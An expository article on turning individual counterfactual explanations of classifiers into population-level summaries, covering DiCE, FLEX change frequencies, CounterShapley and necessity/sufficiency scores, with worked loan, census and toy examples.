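# Global counterfactual summaries: turning individual counterfactual explanations into statements about a model

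## From one person's counterfactual to a statement about a group

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different about a case for a model to reach another decision. A global counterfactual summary describes which changes flip the model's decisions across a population, how often, and for whom. Most research on both concerns classifiers, which are programs that use recorded facts to sort cases into classes such as "approve" and "refuse". Each recorded fact, such as an applicant's income or age, is called a feature, and the class assigned to a case is called the prediction.

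Suppose a bank's classifier refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year. The bank may be unable to give a useful reason, because many classifiers are black boxes. One can enter a record and see the prediction, but the calculation that produces it is too complicated to follow. Even the small neural network trained as a demonstration in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) had 941 adjustable weights. The paper proposes telling the applicant which external facts the decision depended on, without explaining the calculation. In this case, the bank would have offered the loan if the applicant's income had been £45,000 and everything else on the record had stayed the same.

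The altered record, with £45,000 in the income column, is the counterfactual, and the statement of the change is the counterfactual explanation. *GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023) also draws this distinction. A counterfactual is valid if the model returns a different output for the altered record. If the applicant could make the change and so turn the refusal into an approval, the change is also recourse. Because the statement is about the model, none of this requires a theory of how incomes rise in the real world or what else in a person's life would change with them.

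Wachter and colleagues read European data protection law as giving people no binding right to an explanation of automated decisions. They wanted a kind of explanation that companies could give anyway, and they named three uses for it, all for the person who got the decision: understanding the decision, contesting it, and knowing what to change before applying again.

### How a generator finds a counterfactual

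Many altered records would get the loan, including one with an income of ten million pounds. A generator, the algorithm that searches for counterfactuals, therefore needs a way to choose among them. According to the review in *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues, 2023), the usual method is to take all inputs that the model puts in a different class and pick the one with the smallest penalty, which is most often its distance from the original.

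Wachter and colleagues turn this into a single quantity to minimise. Write x for the original record, x′ for a candidate counterfactual, f for the model's output and y′ for the output the person wants. The generator solves

min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is the prediction loss, which grows as the model's output for the candidate moves away from the desired output. The second is the distance between the candidate and the original. λ sets how much the prediction loss counts relative to the distance. When λ is small, the candidate with the lowest total is the original record itself, which has zero distance but the wrong prediction. The generator therefore solves for x′, raises λ, and solves again until the output is close enough to y′. It does this from several random starting points, because the search can get stuck at a poor solution, and keeps the best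 result.

The distance adds up the changes feature by feature, each divided by a measure of how much that feature varies in the data:

d(x, x′) = Σⱼ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / MADⱼ

MADⱼ is the median absolute deviation of feature j, which is the median of people's distances from the feature's median value. If the MAD of income were £10,000, the applicant's extra £15,000 would count as 1.5. If the MAD of the number of open accounts were 2, closing one account would count as 0.5. A change of a given size therefore counts for less in a feature that varies widely across people. Adding up absolute differences rather than squares also tends to leave most features unchanged, and an explanation that changes two features is easier to use than one that changes nine slightly.

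The choice of distance can change a counterfactual substantially. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from earlier grade-point average, entrance exam score and race, then looked for counterfactuals that would bring each prediction to the average. One student had a grade-point average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39. Under an ordinary squared distance, the counterfactual lowered the grade-point average to 1.5 and the exam score only to 38.4. When they divided each feature by its standard deviation, the counterfactual for the same student and network had a grade-point average of 3.0 and an exam score of 34. For another student, the ordinary squared distance produced a grade-point average of 8.4.

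One counterfactual per person can also be a poor answer, even when it is the closest one. It may turn on something the person cannot change while an easier route lies slightly further off. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, built the generator DiCE to return several at once. For k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ it minimises

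(1/k) Σᵢ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σᵢ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · det(K)

The first two terms have the same purposes as before, averaged over the set, but the prediction loss is different. A squared loss keeps pushing the prediction towards certainty, which leads to larger changes to the input than necessary. DiCE avoids this by using a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the model's raw score for the wanted class reaches 1 (a probability of about 73 per cent).

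The third term is new, and it has a minus sign because it is a reward. K is a table with one row and one column per counterfactual, and each entry is 1/(1 + the distance between the two counterfactuals). Its determinant, det(K), measures how spread out the set is. For two counterfactuals at distance D, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + D)². This is 0 when the two are identical, 0.75 at distance 1 and about 0.94 at distance 3, so the reward rises quickly and then levels off. Mothilal and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1 after trying a range of values.

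On census data, Mothilal and colleagues' model predicted an income of at most 50,000 dollars for a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school education who worked 45 hours a week in a service job. One of DiCE's counterfactuals gave her a doctorate, self-employment and an age of 34. Another gave her a professional degree and a 57-hour week, and changed her marital status to married. Getting married is poor career advice, and the researchers attribute this change to a correlation in the data between being married and earning more. The counterfactual still correctly shows what changes this model's prediction, which may matter more to an auditor than to her.

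### LIME and SHAP

Attribution methods are an older alternative to counterfactuals. They score each feature's contribution to a prediction. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), runs many altered copies of one input through the model. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original, and uses that model's coefficients as the scores. SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), takes the difference between the model's prediction for one case and its average prediction, and divides it among the features. Each feature's share is the change in the expected prediction when its value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed.

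A feature's attribution score does not show whether changing that feature would flip the decision. Kommiya Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, give a two-feature model that approves whenever 0.45·x₁ + 0.1·x₂ is at least 0.5. For a case where both features equal 1, LIME and SHAP score x₁ far above x₂, since its coefficient is more than four times as large. But lowering x₂ alone to 0.49 flips the decision.

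### Why a developer or auditor wants more than single cases

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting one prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. They illustrate the difference with a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and got 94 per cent right on posts held back from training. LIME's explanation of a single post gave weight to the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. That explanation suggested a problem with the model, but it took a count over the whole training set to find the cause. The word appeared in 22 per cent of the posts, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

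Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, point out that explanations of individual decisions help people once a model is in use, but a bank or a court has to decide before then whether the model is fit to use. To decide, it needs to know how the model treats groups, such as whether the changes refused applicants could make to get approved differ by race.

A single case can badly mislead an auditor about whether a model is biased. In the law-school example, when race was restricted to its two recorded values, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, while those for white students left race unchanged. An auditor who looked only at white students would have found no sign of the bias. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not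 evidence that it didn't. Although they proposed the method, they thought large-scale statistics were a better tool for finding systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

Researchers have tried three kinds of summary, one of which gives each feature a score. *FLEX* (Keshtmand, Nzoyem and Clark, 2025) generates counterfactuals for a sample of cases and computes each feature's change frequency, the share of counterfactuals in which that feature's value differs from the original. Kommiya Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues also score features, for necessity and sufficiency, by testing whether changing or fixing a feature controls the outcome.

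Another kind of statement about a group is a rule without exceptions. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) defines a global necessary reason as a set of feature values shared by every input that receives a given output. For example, a clean repayment record is a global necessary reason for approval if every applicant the model could ever approve has one.

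The third is a short list of actions, each a change meant for many people. *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (Chatzis, Liartis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of raising income by 5,000 dollars and asking for 20,000 dollars less. Its method splits the population into a few subgroups and assigns one action to each. Ley and colleagues fix only the direction of the change and let its size vary from person to person. Methods for single cases still outnumber these. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) collects 14 methods for a benchmark, of which ten explain individual cases, including Wachter's and DiCE, and four work on groups or whole populations.

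In these summaries, "population" usually means only the cases that received the unfavourable prediction. Rawal and Lakkaraju, and later Chatzis and colleagues, summarise only these affected individuals. Keshtmand and colleagues sample 200 cases with the undesirable prediction, and Furman and colleagues explain only test cases outside the target class. This is sensible for recourse, since people whose loans were approved do not need it. But such a summary does not show how narrowly those people were approved, or what changes would have led to a rejection. Amgoud and Cooper's rules, by contrast, must hold for every possible combination of feature values, including those that no one in the data has.

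### A classifier with nine cases

Amgoud and Cooper illustrate their definitions with a small classifier that picks an outing for a friend based on two features, the temperature and the friend's favourite activity. It always picks the beach in hot weather. It picks the mountain when the weather is mild and the friend likes climbing, or when the weather is freezing and the friend likes skiing. In all other cases, it picks the cinema.

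| Case | Temperature | Favourite activity | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hot | climbing | beach |
| 2 | mild | climbing | mountain |
| 3 | freezing | reading | cinema |
| 4 | freezing | skiing | mountain |
| 5 | freezing | climbing | cinema |
| 6 | hot | reading | beach |
| 7 | hot | skiing | beach |
| 8 | mild | reading | cinema |
| 9 | mild | skiing | cinema |

Someone has to choose which outcome counts as unfavourable. Suppose the friend in case 3, who likes reading on a freezing day, is tired of the cinema and would accept any other outcome. Four records differ from case 3 in one feature. Changing the weather to mild (case 8) or reading to climbing (case 5) still gives the cinema. Changing the weather to hot (case 6) gives the beach, and changing reading to skiing (case 4) gives the mountain. So (hot, reading) and (freezing, skiing) are both valid counterfactuals at the smallest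 possible distance, and a generator that returns only one has to break the tie.

DiCE would not have to if the friend asked for two counterfactuals. Its search needs a model with smooth outputs, which a lookup table lacks, but the scores can be calculated by hand. For categorical features, DiCE counts a changed feature as 1 and an unchanged one as 0, then averages over the features, so each of the two counterfactuals is at distance 0.5 from case 3. They differ from each other in both features, so the distance between them is 1, which gives a diversity reward of 0.75. The prediction loss is zero for valid counterfactuals, so the pair scores 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.5. Lower scores are better, and the next best pair of valid counterfactuals scores −0.375.

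The answer depends on what the friend asks for. If the friend wants the mountain in particular, the hot day doesn't qualify, because it leads to the beach. It can't serve as recourse in any case, because nobody can control the weather, so the remaining option is learning to like skiing.

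## Counting how often each feature changes

The simplest summary of a large set of counterfactuals is a count of how often each feature changes. If three quarters of the counterfactuals for refused loan applicants change the credit score and one in fifty changes the number of dependants, the credit score probably has more influence on the model's decisions.

Counterfactual generators penalise distance from the original record, so they should change a feature only if doing so helps to flip the prediction. Kommiya Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues therefore use how often a feature changes as its importance score. Counting the changes requires only the model's outputs.

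Counting also gives good results on models where the right answer is known. *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens, 2023) tested it on a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, trained on artificial data with three informative features and three random ones. The informative features appeared in 84, 36 and 31 per cent of the counterfactuals, which were generated with NICE, and the random ones in 3 to 7 per cent. The random features scored above zero because the forest had picked up some of the noise. In another test, a small decision tree used only three of five features, and the counterfactuals never changed the other two. LIME gave those two features small but nonzero scores in every explanation.

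### Words on web pages

This kind of counting is older than Wachter and colleagues' 2017 paper. In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (2014), Martens and Provost studied a classifier that kept advertisements off web pages with adult content. Their explanation for a page is a set of words whose removal changes the page's class, where every word in the set is needed for the change. The page without those words is a counterfactual, although the only change allowed is deletion.

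For 100 pages that a classifier had labelled as adult, one study found up to ten explanations each and ranked the words by how many explanations contained them. The top five were "adult", "age", "enter", "site" and "sex". Words like "enter" make sense because many adult sites open with a page asking visitors to confirm their age.

Martens and Provost compared this ranking with four others, including one by each word's weight in the model. They took the top words from each list and checked how many pages had an explanation made up entirely of those words. With the weight ranking, it took more than 2,000 words to explain half the pages. Ranking by count did best, but it had an advantage because the counts came from explanations of the same 100 pages. It also favours common words such as "are", which made the top ten, because a word can be deleted only from pages that contain it.

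The explanations for those 100 pages used 810 different words. Martens and Provost concluded that the reasons varied too much for a short list to replace the individual explanations, and treated the ranking as a useful by-product.

### Two ways of averaging

For records with fixed columns, the count is a pair of short formulas. Suppose a generator returns Nᵢ counterfactuals for person i. That person's change frequency for feature j is

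fⱼ(i) = (1/Nᵢ) Σₖ 1[x′ⱼ(i,k) ≠ xⱼ(i)]

where xⱼ(i) is the original value, x′ⱼ(i,k) is the value in the k-th counterfactual, and the bracket counts 1 if they differ and 0 if they don't. Keshtmand and colleagues get the population's score in FLEX by averaging over n people:

Fⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ fⱼ(i)

The software package for DiCE has a function for global importance that works slightly differently. It puts everyone's counterfactuals in one pool and computes the share of the pool that changed the feature:

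Gⱼ = Σᵢ Nᵢ fⱼ(i) / Σᵢ Nᵢ

Averaging gives each person the same weight, and pooling gives each counterfactual the same weight. Amgoud and Cooper's outing classifier shows the difference. Four of its nine cases lead to the cinema. Taking the cinema as the unwanted outcome, these are all the changes to a single feature that avoid it:

| Case | Record | New temperatures that work | New activities that work | Temperature frequency | Activity frequency |
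|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | freezing, reading | hot | skiing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | freezing, climbing | hot, mild | skiing | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 8 | mild, reading | hot | climbing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 | mild, skiing | hot, freezing | climbing | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Six of the ten counterfactuals change the temperature and four change the activity, so pooling gives 0.60 for temperature and 0.40 for activity. Averaging the last two columns gives 0.58 and 0.42.

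The scores differ because cases 5 and 9 have three counterfactuals each, while cases 3 and 8 have two. Cases 5 and 9 are half of the cases but supply six of the ten counterfactuals in the pool, and theirs mostly change temperature. In general, Gⱼ − Fⱼ equals the covariance between Nᵢ and fⱼ(i), divided by the mean of Nᵢ. This covariance can be zero even when Nᵢ varies, but the scores are guaranteed to agree only when every case has the same number of counterfactuals. If counterfactuals may change both features at once, each cinema case has five, one for each record with a different outcome, and both methods give 0.80 for temperature and 0.70 for activity.

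People end up with unequal numbers of counterfactuals when a search finds fewer than requested. The DiCE function requires at least ten people and at least ten requested counterfactuals for each, but it skips anyone for whom the search found none and gives less weight to those for whom it found only a few. These may well be the people furthest from approval. Averaging avoids this problem if it divides each person's total by the number of counterfactuals found. FLEX's published algorithm divides by the number requested, so if a search found six of ten, it would treat the missing four as counterfactuals that changed nothing.

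With either formula, the scores for all features add up to the mean number of features changed per counterfactual. In the cinema example, the total is 1 for single-feature changes and 1.5 when both features may change. Because the total rises when a generator changes more features per counterfactual, the scores are not shares of a whole, and a score of 0.2 may mean different things in different studies.

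*Explainable Counterfactual Reasoning in Depression Medication Selection at Multi-Levels (Personalized and Population)* (Qin, Chignell and colleagues, 2025) uses DiCE-based counts to rank 17 symptoms of depression by their influence on a model that predicted which of two classes of antidepressant a patient would get. The paper presents the results as evidence of how symptoms causally influence prescribing, but this claim is too strong. The records came from randomised trials, where chance largely decides who gets which drug, so the counts can show which symptoms the model relied on but not how doctors choose.

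### What counts as a change

For a categorical feature such as education, any new value is a change. Numbers are harder, because a generator may move an income by £3. DiCE's function ignores only differences small enough to be rounding error. FLEX lets the analyst set a threshold τ for each continuous feature, and counts a change only if

|x′ⱼ − xⱼ| / range(Xⱼ) > τⱼ

where the range is the highest value in the training data minus the lowest. For a credit score that runs from 300 to 900, a threshold of 0.1 ignores changes of up to 60 points. Keshtmand and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on loan data and found that the credit score changed often, but not always by much.

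The threshold is better suited to removing trivial edits that the generator left in, and a higher threshold is not a stricter test of importance. If 20 extra points on a credit score are enough to get a loan approved, the model is very sensitive to the credit score, yet a threshold of 0.1 discards that change. Changes to categorical features always count in full, so these features rise in the ranking as τ increases. Because the range depends on the two most extreme records, one very rich applicant can make everyone else's income changes look small.

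FLEX also computes the average size of the changes to each continuous feature, as a fraction of the feature's range:

μⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/Nᵢ) Σₖ |x′ⱼ(i,k) − xⱼ(i)| / range(Xⱼ)

This average includes counterfactuals that don't change the feature, which contribute zero. A feature that always changes by 2 per cent of its range has a μ of 0.02, and so does one that changes by half its range in 4 per cent of counterfactuals. The frequency is needed to tell them apart. If everyone has the same number of counterfactuals and τ is zero, dividing μ by the frequency gives the average size of a change when the feature does change.

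### Accidents and loans

Keshtmand and colleagues tested FLEX on two random forests. One predicted the severity of road accidents in Addis Ababa from 12,316 records, with 83 per cent accuracy on held-out records. The other predicted loan approvals from 4,269 records, with 98 per cent accuracy. For each model, they sampled 200 cases with the unwanted prediction (a severe accident or a refused loan) and used DiCE to generate ten counterfactuals per case.

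For the accidents, they did not let DiCE change features such as age and sex. These are the scores for the other nine, with the standard deviation across cases after the ± sign:

| Accident feature | Change frequency | Rank by frequency | Rank by SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving experience | 0.34 ± 0.24 | 1 | 3 |
| Cause of accident | 0.33 ± 0.23 | 2 | 2 |
| Type of junction | 0.29 ± 0.24 | 3 | 1 |
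| Type of collision | 0.28 ± 0.22 | 4 | 6 |
| Vehicle movement | 0.23 ± 0.22 | 5 | 4 |
| Weather conditions | 0.22 ± 0.22 | 6 | 7 |
| Pedestrian movement | 0.22 ± 0.17 | 7 | 9 |
| Light conditions | 0.20 ± 0.21 | 8 | 5 |
| Road surface type | 0.10 ± 0.13 | 9 | 8 |

The frequencies add up to 2.2, so the average counterfactual changed about two features. No single feature dominates. The loan model is very different:

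| Loan feature | Change frequency | Rank by frequency | Rank by SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 0.76 ± 0.24 | 1 | 1 |
| Loan term | 0.20 ± 0.18 | 2 | 2 |
| Loan amount | 0.16 ± 0.19 | 3 | 3 |
| Luxury assets | 0.08 ± 0.12 | 4= | 5 |
| Bank assets | 0.08 ± 0.12 | 4= | 8 |
| Number of dependants | 0.08 ± 0.10 | 4= | 9 |
| Annual income | 0.06 ± 0.11 | 7 | 4 |
| Commercial assets | 0.05 ± 0.12 | 8= | 7 |
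| Education | 0.05 ± 0.11 | 8= | 10 |
| Residential assets | 0.04 ± 0.08 | 10 | 6 |
| Self-employment | 0.03 ± 0.07 | 11 | 11 |

These add up to about 1.6. Three quarters of the counterfactuals changed the credit score, and only 6 per cent changed the applicant's income. An applicant who expected a pay rise to get the loan approved would usually have been wrong about this model.

FLEX's standard deviations mainly show how much the cases differ from one another, although Keshtmand and colleagues count them among the method's advantages because they show uncertainty. The uncertainty in an average over 200 cases is the standard deviation divided by the square root of 200, so a standard deviation of 0.24 gives a standard error of about 0.017. Driving experience and cause of accident, at 0.34 and 0.33, are therefore effectively tied, while the gap between either of them and road surface is far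 too large to be chance. Some of the spread also comes from having only ten counterfactuals per case. If driving experience had the same 34 per cent chance of changing in every counterfactual, independently of the others, the standard deviation would still be about 0.15. The rest of the spread suggests real variation between cases, and FLEX can also compute frequencies for small groups of similar cases.

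The rankings by frequency are close to SHAP's. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, is about 0.77 for the accidents and 0.75 for the loans. For each model, the same three features top both rankings, although the accident features come in a different order. Further down the loan table, small differences in frequency cause larger differences in rank. Annual income is seventh by frequency and fourth by SHAP, but its frequency is only 0.02 below that of the features tied for fourth.

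I would not take this agreement as proof that either method is right, since neither ranking is known to be correct. The agreement is also unreliable, because other experiments have found much weaker agreement, and different generators can produce different rankings for the same model.

### Is counting cheaper than SHAP?

Keshtmand and colleagues describe FLEX as much more efficient than SHAP. For F features, n cases and N counterfactuals per case, they count F · n · N operations for FLEX and 2^F · n for KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model. For the loan data, that is 22,000 operations for FLEX and 409,600 for KernelSHAP. Each extra feature would double KernelSHAP's total but add only 2,000 operations to FLEX's.

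The comparison leaves out a computationally intensive step, generating the counterfactuals. FLEX's 22,000 operations compare values in counterfactuals that already exist, whereas KernelSHAP's operations involve running the model. DiCE also had to run the model repeatedly to generate each of the 2,000 counterfactuals. If it needed more than about 205 runs per counterfactual, it ran the model more times than KernelSHAP would have, according to Keshtmand and colleagues' formula.

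That formula may, however, understate how many runs KernelSHAP needs. Meulemeester and colleagues put the number at up to L · 2^F per case, where L is the number of background records used to estimate the average prediction. With 100 background records, the break-even point rises to about 20,500 runs per counterfactual. But both of FLEX's test models were random forests, and SHAP has a faster version for tree-based models, TreeSHAP. Without measured running times that include the search, there's no good reason to believe FLEX is faster. The better argument for counting, it seems to me, is that it takes almost no extra computation when a bank has already generated counterfactuals for its refused applicants.

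### Dividing the credit within a counterfactual

A count gives every changed feature full credit, even if one of them did all the work. Meulemeester and colleagues' method, CounterShapley, divides the credit by applying the changes one at a time. It records how much the model's score rises at each step, repeats this for every possible order, and averages the results. For a counterfactual that changes a set δ of K features, feature j's value is

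φⱼ = Σ over V ⊆ δ∖{j} of [ |V|! (K − |V| − 1)! / K! ] · ( M(V ∪ {j}) − M(V) )

Here M(V) is the model's score for the original record with only the changes in V applied, and the fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly those changes come before j. The values add up to the difference between the counterfactual's score and the original's.

Meulemeester and colleagues give the example of a 20-year-old with a salary of 1,200 dollars whose credit card application scores 0.2, below the 0.5 needed for approval. A salary of 4,000 dollars and an age of 28 would raise the score to 0.95. CounterShapley attributes 53.3 per cent of the increase (about 0.40 points) to salary and 46.7 per cent (about 0.35 points) to age.

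Suppose the new salary alone would raise the score to 0.35 and the new age alone would raise it to 0.30, which fits those figures. If salary changes first, it adds 0.15 and age then adds 0.60. If age changes first, it adds 0.10 and salary then adds 0.65. Averaged over the two orders, salary adds 0.40 and age adds 0.35. Meulemeester and colleagues also offer a greedy method that needs less computation and applies the most helpful change at each step. Here it would use only the salary-first order and give age 80 per cent of the credit, even though salary is the more helpful first change.

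The cinema example shows how CounterShapley differs from counting. Take case 3, a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, and score the cinema as 0 and any other outing as 1. One counterfactual is a hot day with a friend who likes climbing. The heat alone is enough to avoid the cinema and the climbing makes no difference, so temperature gets 1 and activity gets 0. Another is a mild day with a friend who likes climbing. Neither change avoids the cinema without the other, so each gets 0.5. A count would record both features as changed in both counterfactuals.

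Unneeded changes like the climbing also appear in real output. Meulemeester and colleagues found that one of DiCE's counterfactuals for a census record changed the person's occupation, although the other changes were enough to flip the prediction. In a wine-quality model, they found a feature with a negative value. Changing it alone lowered the score for the wanted class, but the prediction flipped only when it changed along with the others.

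CounterShapley considers only the features that changed, so it needs 2^K model runs per counterfactual when K features change, or four when two change. Meulemeester and colleagues point out that generating the counterfactual takes additional time, which varies greatly between generators. They also average CounterShapley values over many cases to describe the whole model. People who start further below the threshold can have more weight in this average because their scores have further to rise.

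Neither counting nor CounterShapley uses the search's failures. A generator might alter some feature in nearly every record it tries, whether or not the prediction flips, and that feature would get a high change frequency anyway. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025), in *CID*, compare the altered records that flip the prediction with those that don't. For each case they generate 50 of each kind, draw a smooth curve of a feature's values in each group, and score the feature by how little the two curves overlap:

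d = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

The score is 0 when the curves p and q are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. Conti and colleagues report that, in experiments on diabetes and heart disease data, CID's rankings reflected what the models relied on more faithfully than the other methods' rankings did. But when they repeated the calculation 100 times for one patient in each dataset, CID's scores varied more from run to run than DiCE's change frequencies did.

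## Testing what must be changed and what must be kept

A high change frequency for the credit score doesn't show whether a better score alone would have got anyone a loan, because other features often changed along with it. It also doesn't show whether the same people could have got the loan with their credit scores left as they were.

Kommiya Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues test separately whether a feature's value is necessary for a prediction and whether it is sufficient. For necessity, they let the generator change only that feature and check whether the prediction flips. For sufficiency, they hold the feature's value fixed, let all the other features vary, and check whether the prediction stays the same.

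### But-for causes

The necessity test is based on the idea of a but-for cause, which is also used in law. For example, a driver's speeding is a but-for cause of an accident if the accident would not have happened without it. A feature value is a but-for cause of a prediction if changing only that value in the record changes the prediction.

Take a model with three yes/no features that approves an applicant when 0.4·x₁ + 0.1·x₂ + 0.1·x₃ is at least 0.5. An applicant who has all three features scores 0.6. Without x₁ the score falls to 0.2 and the model rejects the applicant, so x₁ is a but-for cause of the approval. Without x₂ the score is 0.5, which is still enough, so x₂ is not a but-for cause, and neither is x₃. But the applicant does need either x₂ or x₃. Philosophers call such features "actual causes", a term that requires only that a feature's value would make the difference under some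 setting of the other features. x₂ would make the difference if x₃ were missing, and vice versa. All three features are actual causes, so this test can't distinguish the feature with the large weight from the two with small weights.

A value is sufficient if the prediction stays the same whatever values the other features take. None of these three features qualifies, since x₁ alone scores only 0.4. Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues expect real models to have few values that are fully necessary or fully sufficient, so they measure the degree of each:

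α = Pr(changing xⱼ alone flips the output, given that xⱼ = a and the output is y*)

β = Pr(the output is y*, given that xⱼ is held at a)

Counterfactual methods are closer to α, and LIME and SHAP are closer to β. A feature can therefore rank high under one kind of method and low under the other without either ranking being wrong.

Nobody can try every possible record for a model with many features, so the researchers estimate both quantities with a generator. For N cases and k counterfactuals requested per case, the scores are

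necessity = (number found when only feature j may change) / (k · N)

sufficiency = (number found when all features may change − number found when feature j is fixed) / (k · N)

Only valid, distinct counterfactuals count. The sufficiency score starts from the number found with all features free to change because a generator sometimes fails even then, and those failures should not raise feature j's score.

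### Temperature and activity

The outing classifier is small enough to test without a generator. In each of the four cinema cases, each feature can take two other values, which makes eight trials per feature. Changing only the temperature gives a prediction other than cinema in six of the eight trials, and changing only the activity does so in four. So the necessity of temperature is 75 per cent and that of activity is 50 per cent.

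These figures depend on counting the share of new values that work. One could instead require only that some new value works, or insist that every new value does:

| Test on the four cinema cases | Temperature | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| At least one new value avoids the cinema | 100% | 100% |
| Share of new values that avoid it | 75% | 50% |
| Every new value avoids it | 50% | 0% |

If a feature counts as necessary when at least one change to it avoids the cinema outcome, temperature and activity both score 100 per cent. Changing the temperature to hot always avoids that outcome, and each cinema case also has one activity that would avoid it. If every change to the feature must avoid the outcome, activity scores zero. A statement such as "temperature is necessary in 75 per cent of cases" is hard to interpret without the test used to calculate it.

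In the sufficiency test, holding the temperature fixed and changing the activity leaves the friend at the cinema in four of eight trials (50 per cent). Holding the activity fixed and changing the temperature does so in two of eight (25 per cent). With only two features, holding one fixed is the same as changing only the other, so each feature's sufficiency is 100 per cent minus the other's necessity. With 20 features, one test's result no longer determines the other's, because fixing one feature leaves 19 free to change.

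### The ceiling in the necessity score

The generator-based scores also depend on k, the number of counterfactuals requested. Suppose a perfect generator finds every valid counterfactual that exists, up to the number requested. Each cinema case has five when both features may change. The scores would be:

| Counterfactuals requested per case | Necessity of temperature | Necessity of activity | Sufficiency of temperature | Sufficiency of activity |
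|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 38% | 25% | 75% | 63% |
| 8 | 19% | 13% | 50% | 44% |

The classifier is the same in every row. Requesting one counterfactual is equivalent to testing whether some change works. Requesting two gives the share of values that work, but only because each feature has exactly two alternatives. Beyond two, the necessity scores fall only because the generator has no other temperatures or activities to try.

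A feature with m possible values has m − 1 alternatives, so its necessity score can't exceed (m − 1)/k, where k is the number of counterfactuals requested. A yes/no feature has only one alternative, so if the analyst requests eight counterfactuals, its score can't exceed 12.5 per cent, even if flipping it changes the prediction for every person in the data. A numerical feature such as income has no such limit in practice. The score is therefore biased against yes/no features, and the bias grows with k. Dividing by the number of alternatives instead of k, when that number is smaller, would remove the bias.

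### Loans, incomes and hospital admissions

Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues used the scores to check whether the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest control a model's predictions. They used three standard datasets. The model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 in Adult-Income, whether a borrower will repay in LendingClub, and whether someone is a good or bad credit risk in German-Credit. The first two datasets have eight features and German-Credit has 20. For 200 test cases from each dataset, they took the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest and ran DiCE and Wachter's method, requesting between one and eight counterfactuals.

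On German-Credit, none of the top three features had a necessity above 50 per cent, and the scores were often below 30 per cent. Changing the features outside the top three produced nearly all the requested counterfactuals. Adult-Income showed the same pattern less strongly. This is weaker evidence against LIME and SHAP than it looks, because on German-Credit it compares changing one feature with changing 17. When the researchers let the top three change together and requested more than one counterfactual, they still didn't get all of them, but comparing three features with 17 is also uneven.

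The order of the rankings was more reliable. Features that LIME and SHAP ranked higher were generally more necessary, except for LIME's second-ranked feature on Adult-Income, which was education for most people.

LendingClub has one dominant feature, the loan grade, which the company assigns using credit scores and other information. LIME ranked it first for 98 per cent of the test cases and SHAP for 73 per cent. Changing LIME's top feature alone almost always flipped the prediction when the researchers requested one counterfactual, but the score dropped quickly as they requested more. When they used DiCE and requested more than four, the features outside the top three scored higher than the grade. Some of that drop must come from the small number of grades. There are only seven, so changing the grade alone gives at most six alternatives, and its score with eight requested can't exceed 75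 per cent. The score will be lower still if only some of the six flip the prediction. The result for a single counterfactual is the better guide here, and it shows that the grade alone usually determines the model's prediction.

The sufficiency scores were low everywhere. On Adult-Income and German-Credit they were close to zero, since DiCE found nearly all the requested counterfactuals with any one of the top features fixed. Even the loan grade stayed below 20 per cent. Wachter's method gave higher sufficiency on LendingClub, but only because it had difficulty finding several different counterfactuals once the top feature was fixed. A failed search raises this score just as a prediction that can't be changed does.

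A near-zero sufficiency score is also weaker evidence than the definition of β suggests. β is the share of situations in which the prediction stays the same, whereas a generator searches for the situations in which it changes. Suppose that with the loan grade fixed, the other features could take 1,000 combinations, and ten of them flipped the prediction. If all combinations were equally likely, β would be 99 per cent, yet a generator that found eight of those ten would reduce the sufficiency score to zero. The experiments show that the prediction can nearly always be changed while each top feature is held fixed, which matters for recourse. They don't show that the top features have little influence on the prediction in ordinary cases.

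The fourth test used a neural network that predicts whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital. It has 222 features: 13 recorded at triage, nine demographic ones, and 200 yes/no entries for complaints such as chest pain. Features that SHAP ranked higher were again more necessary. For LIME, changing the third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing the first or the second. The researchers attribute this to the Emergency Severity Index, a nurse's rating of how urgent the case is, which LIME ranked third for about 26 per cent of patients. The number of values a feature can take may also have contributed, since the index has five levels and a complaint has only two. Sufficiency was again near zero. When asked for eight counterfactuals, DiCE found 68 per cent of them whether or not it had to keep a top feature fixed.

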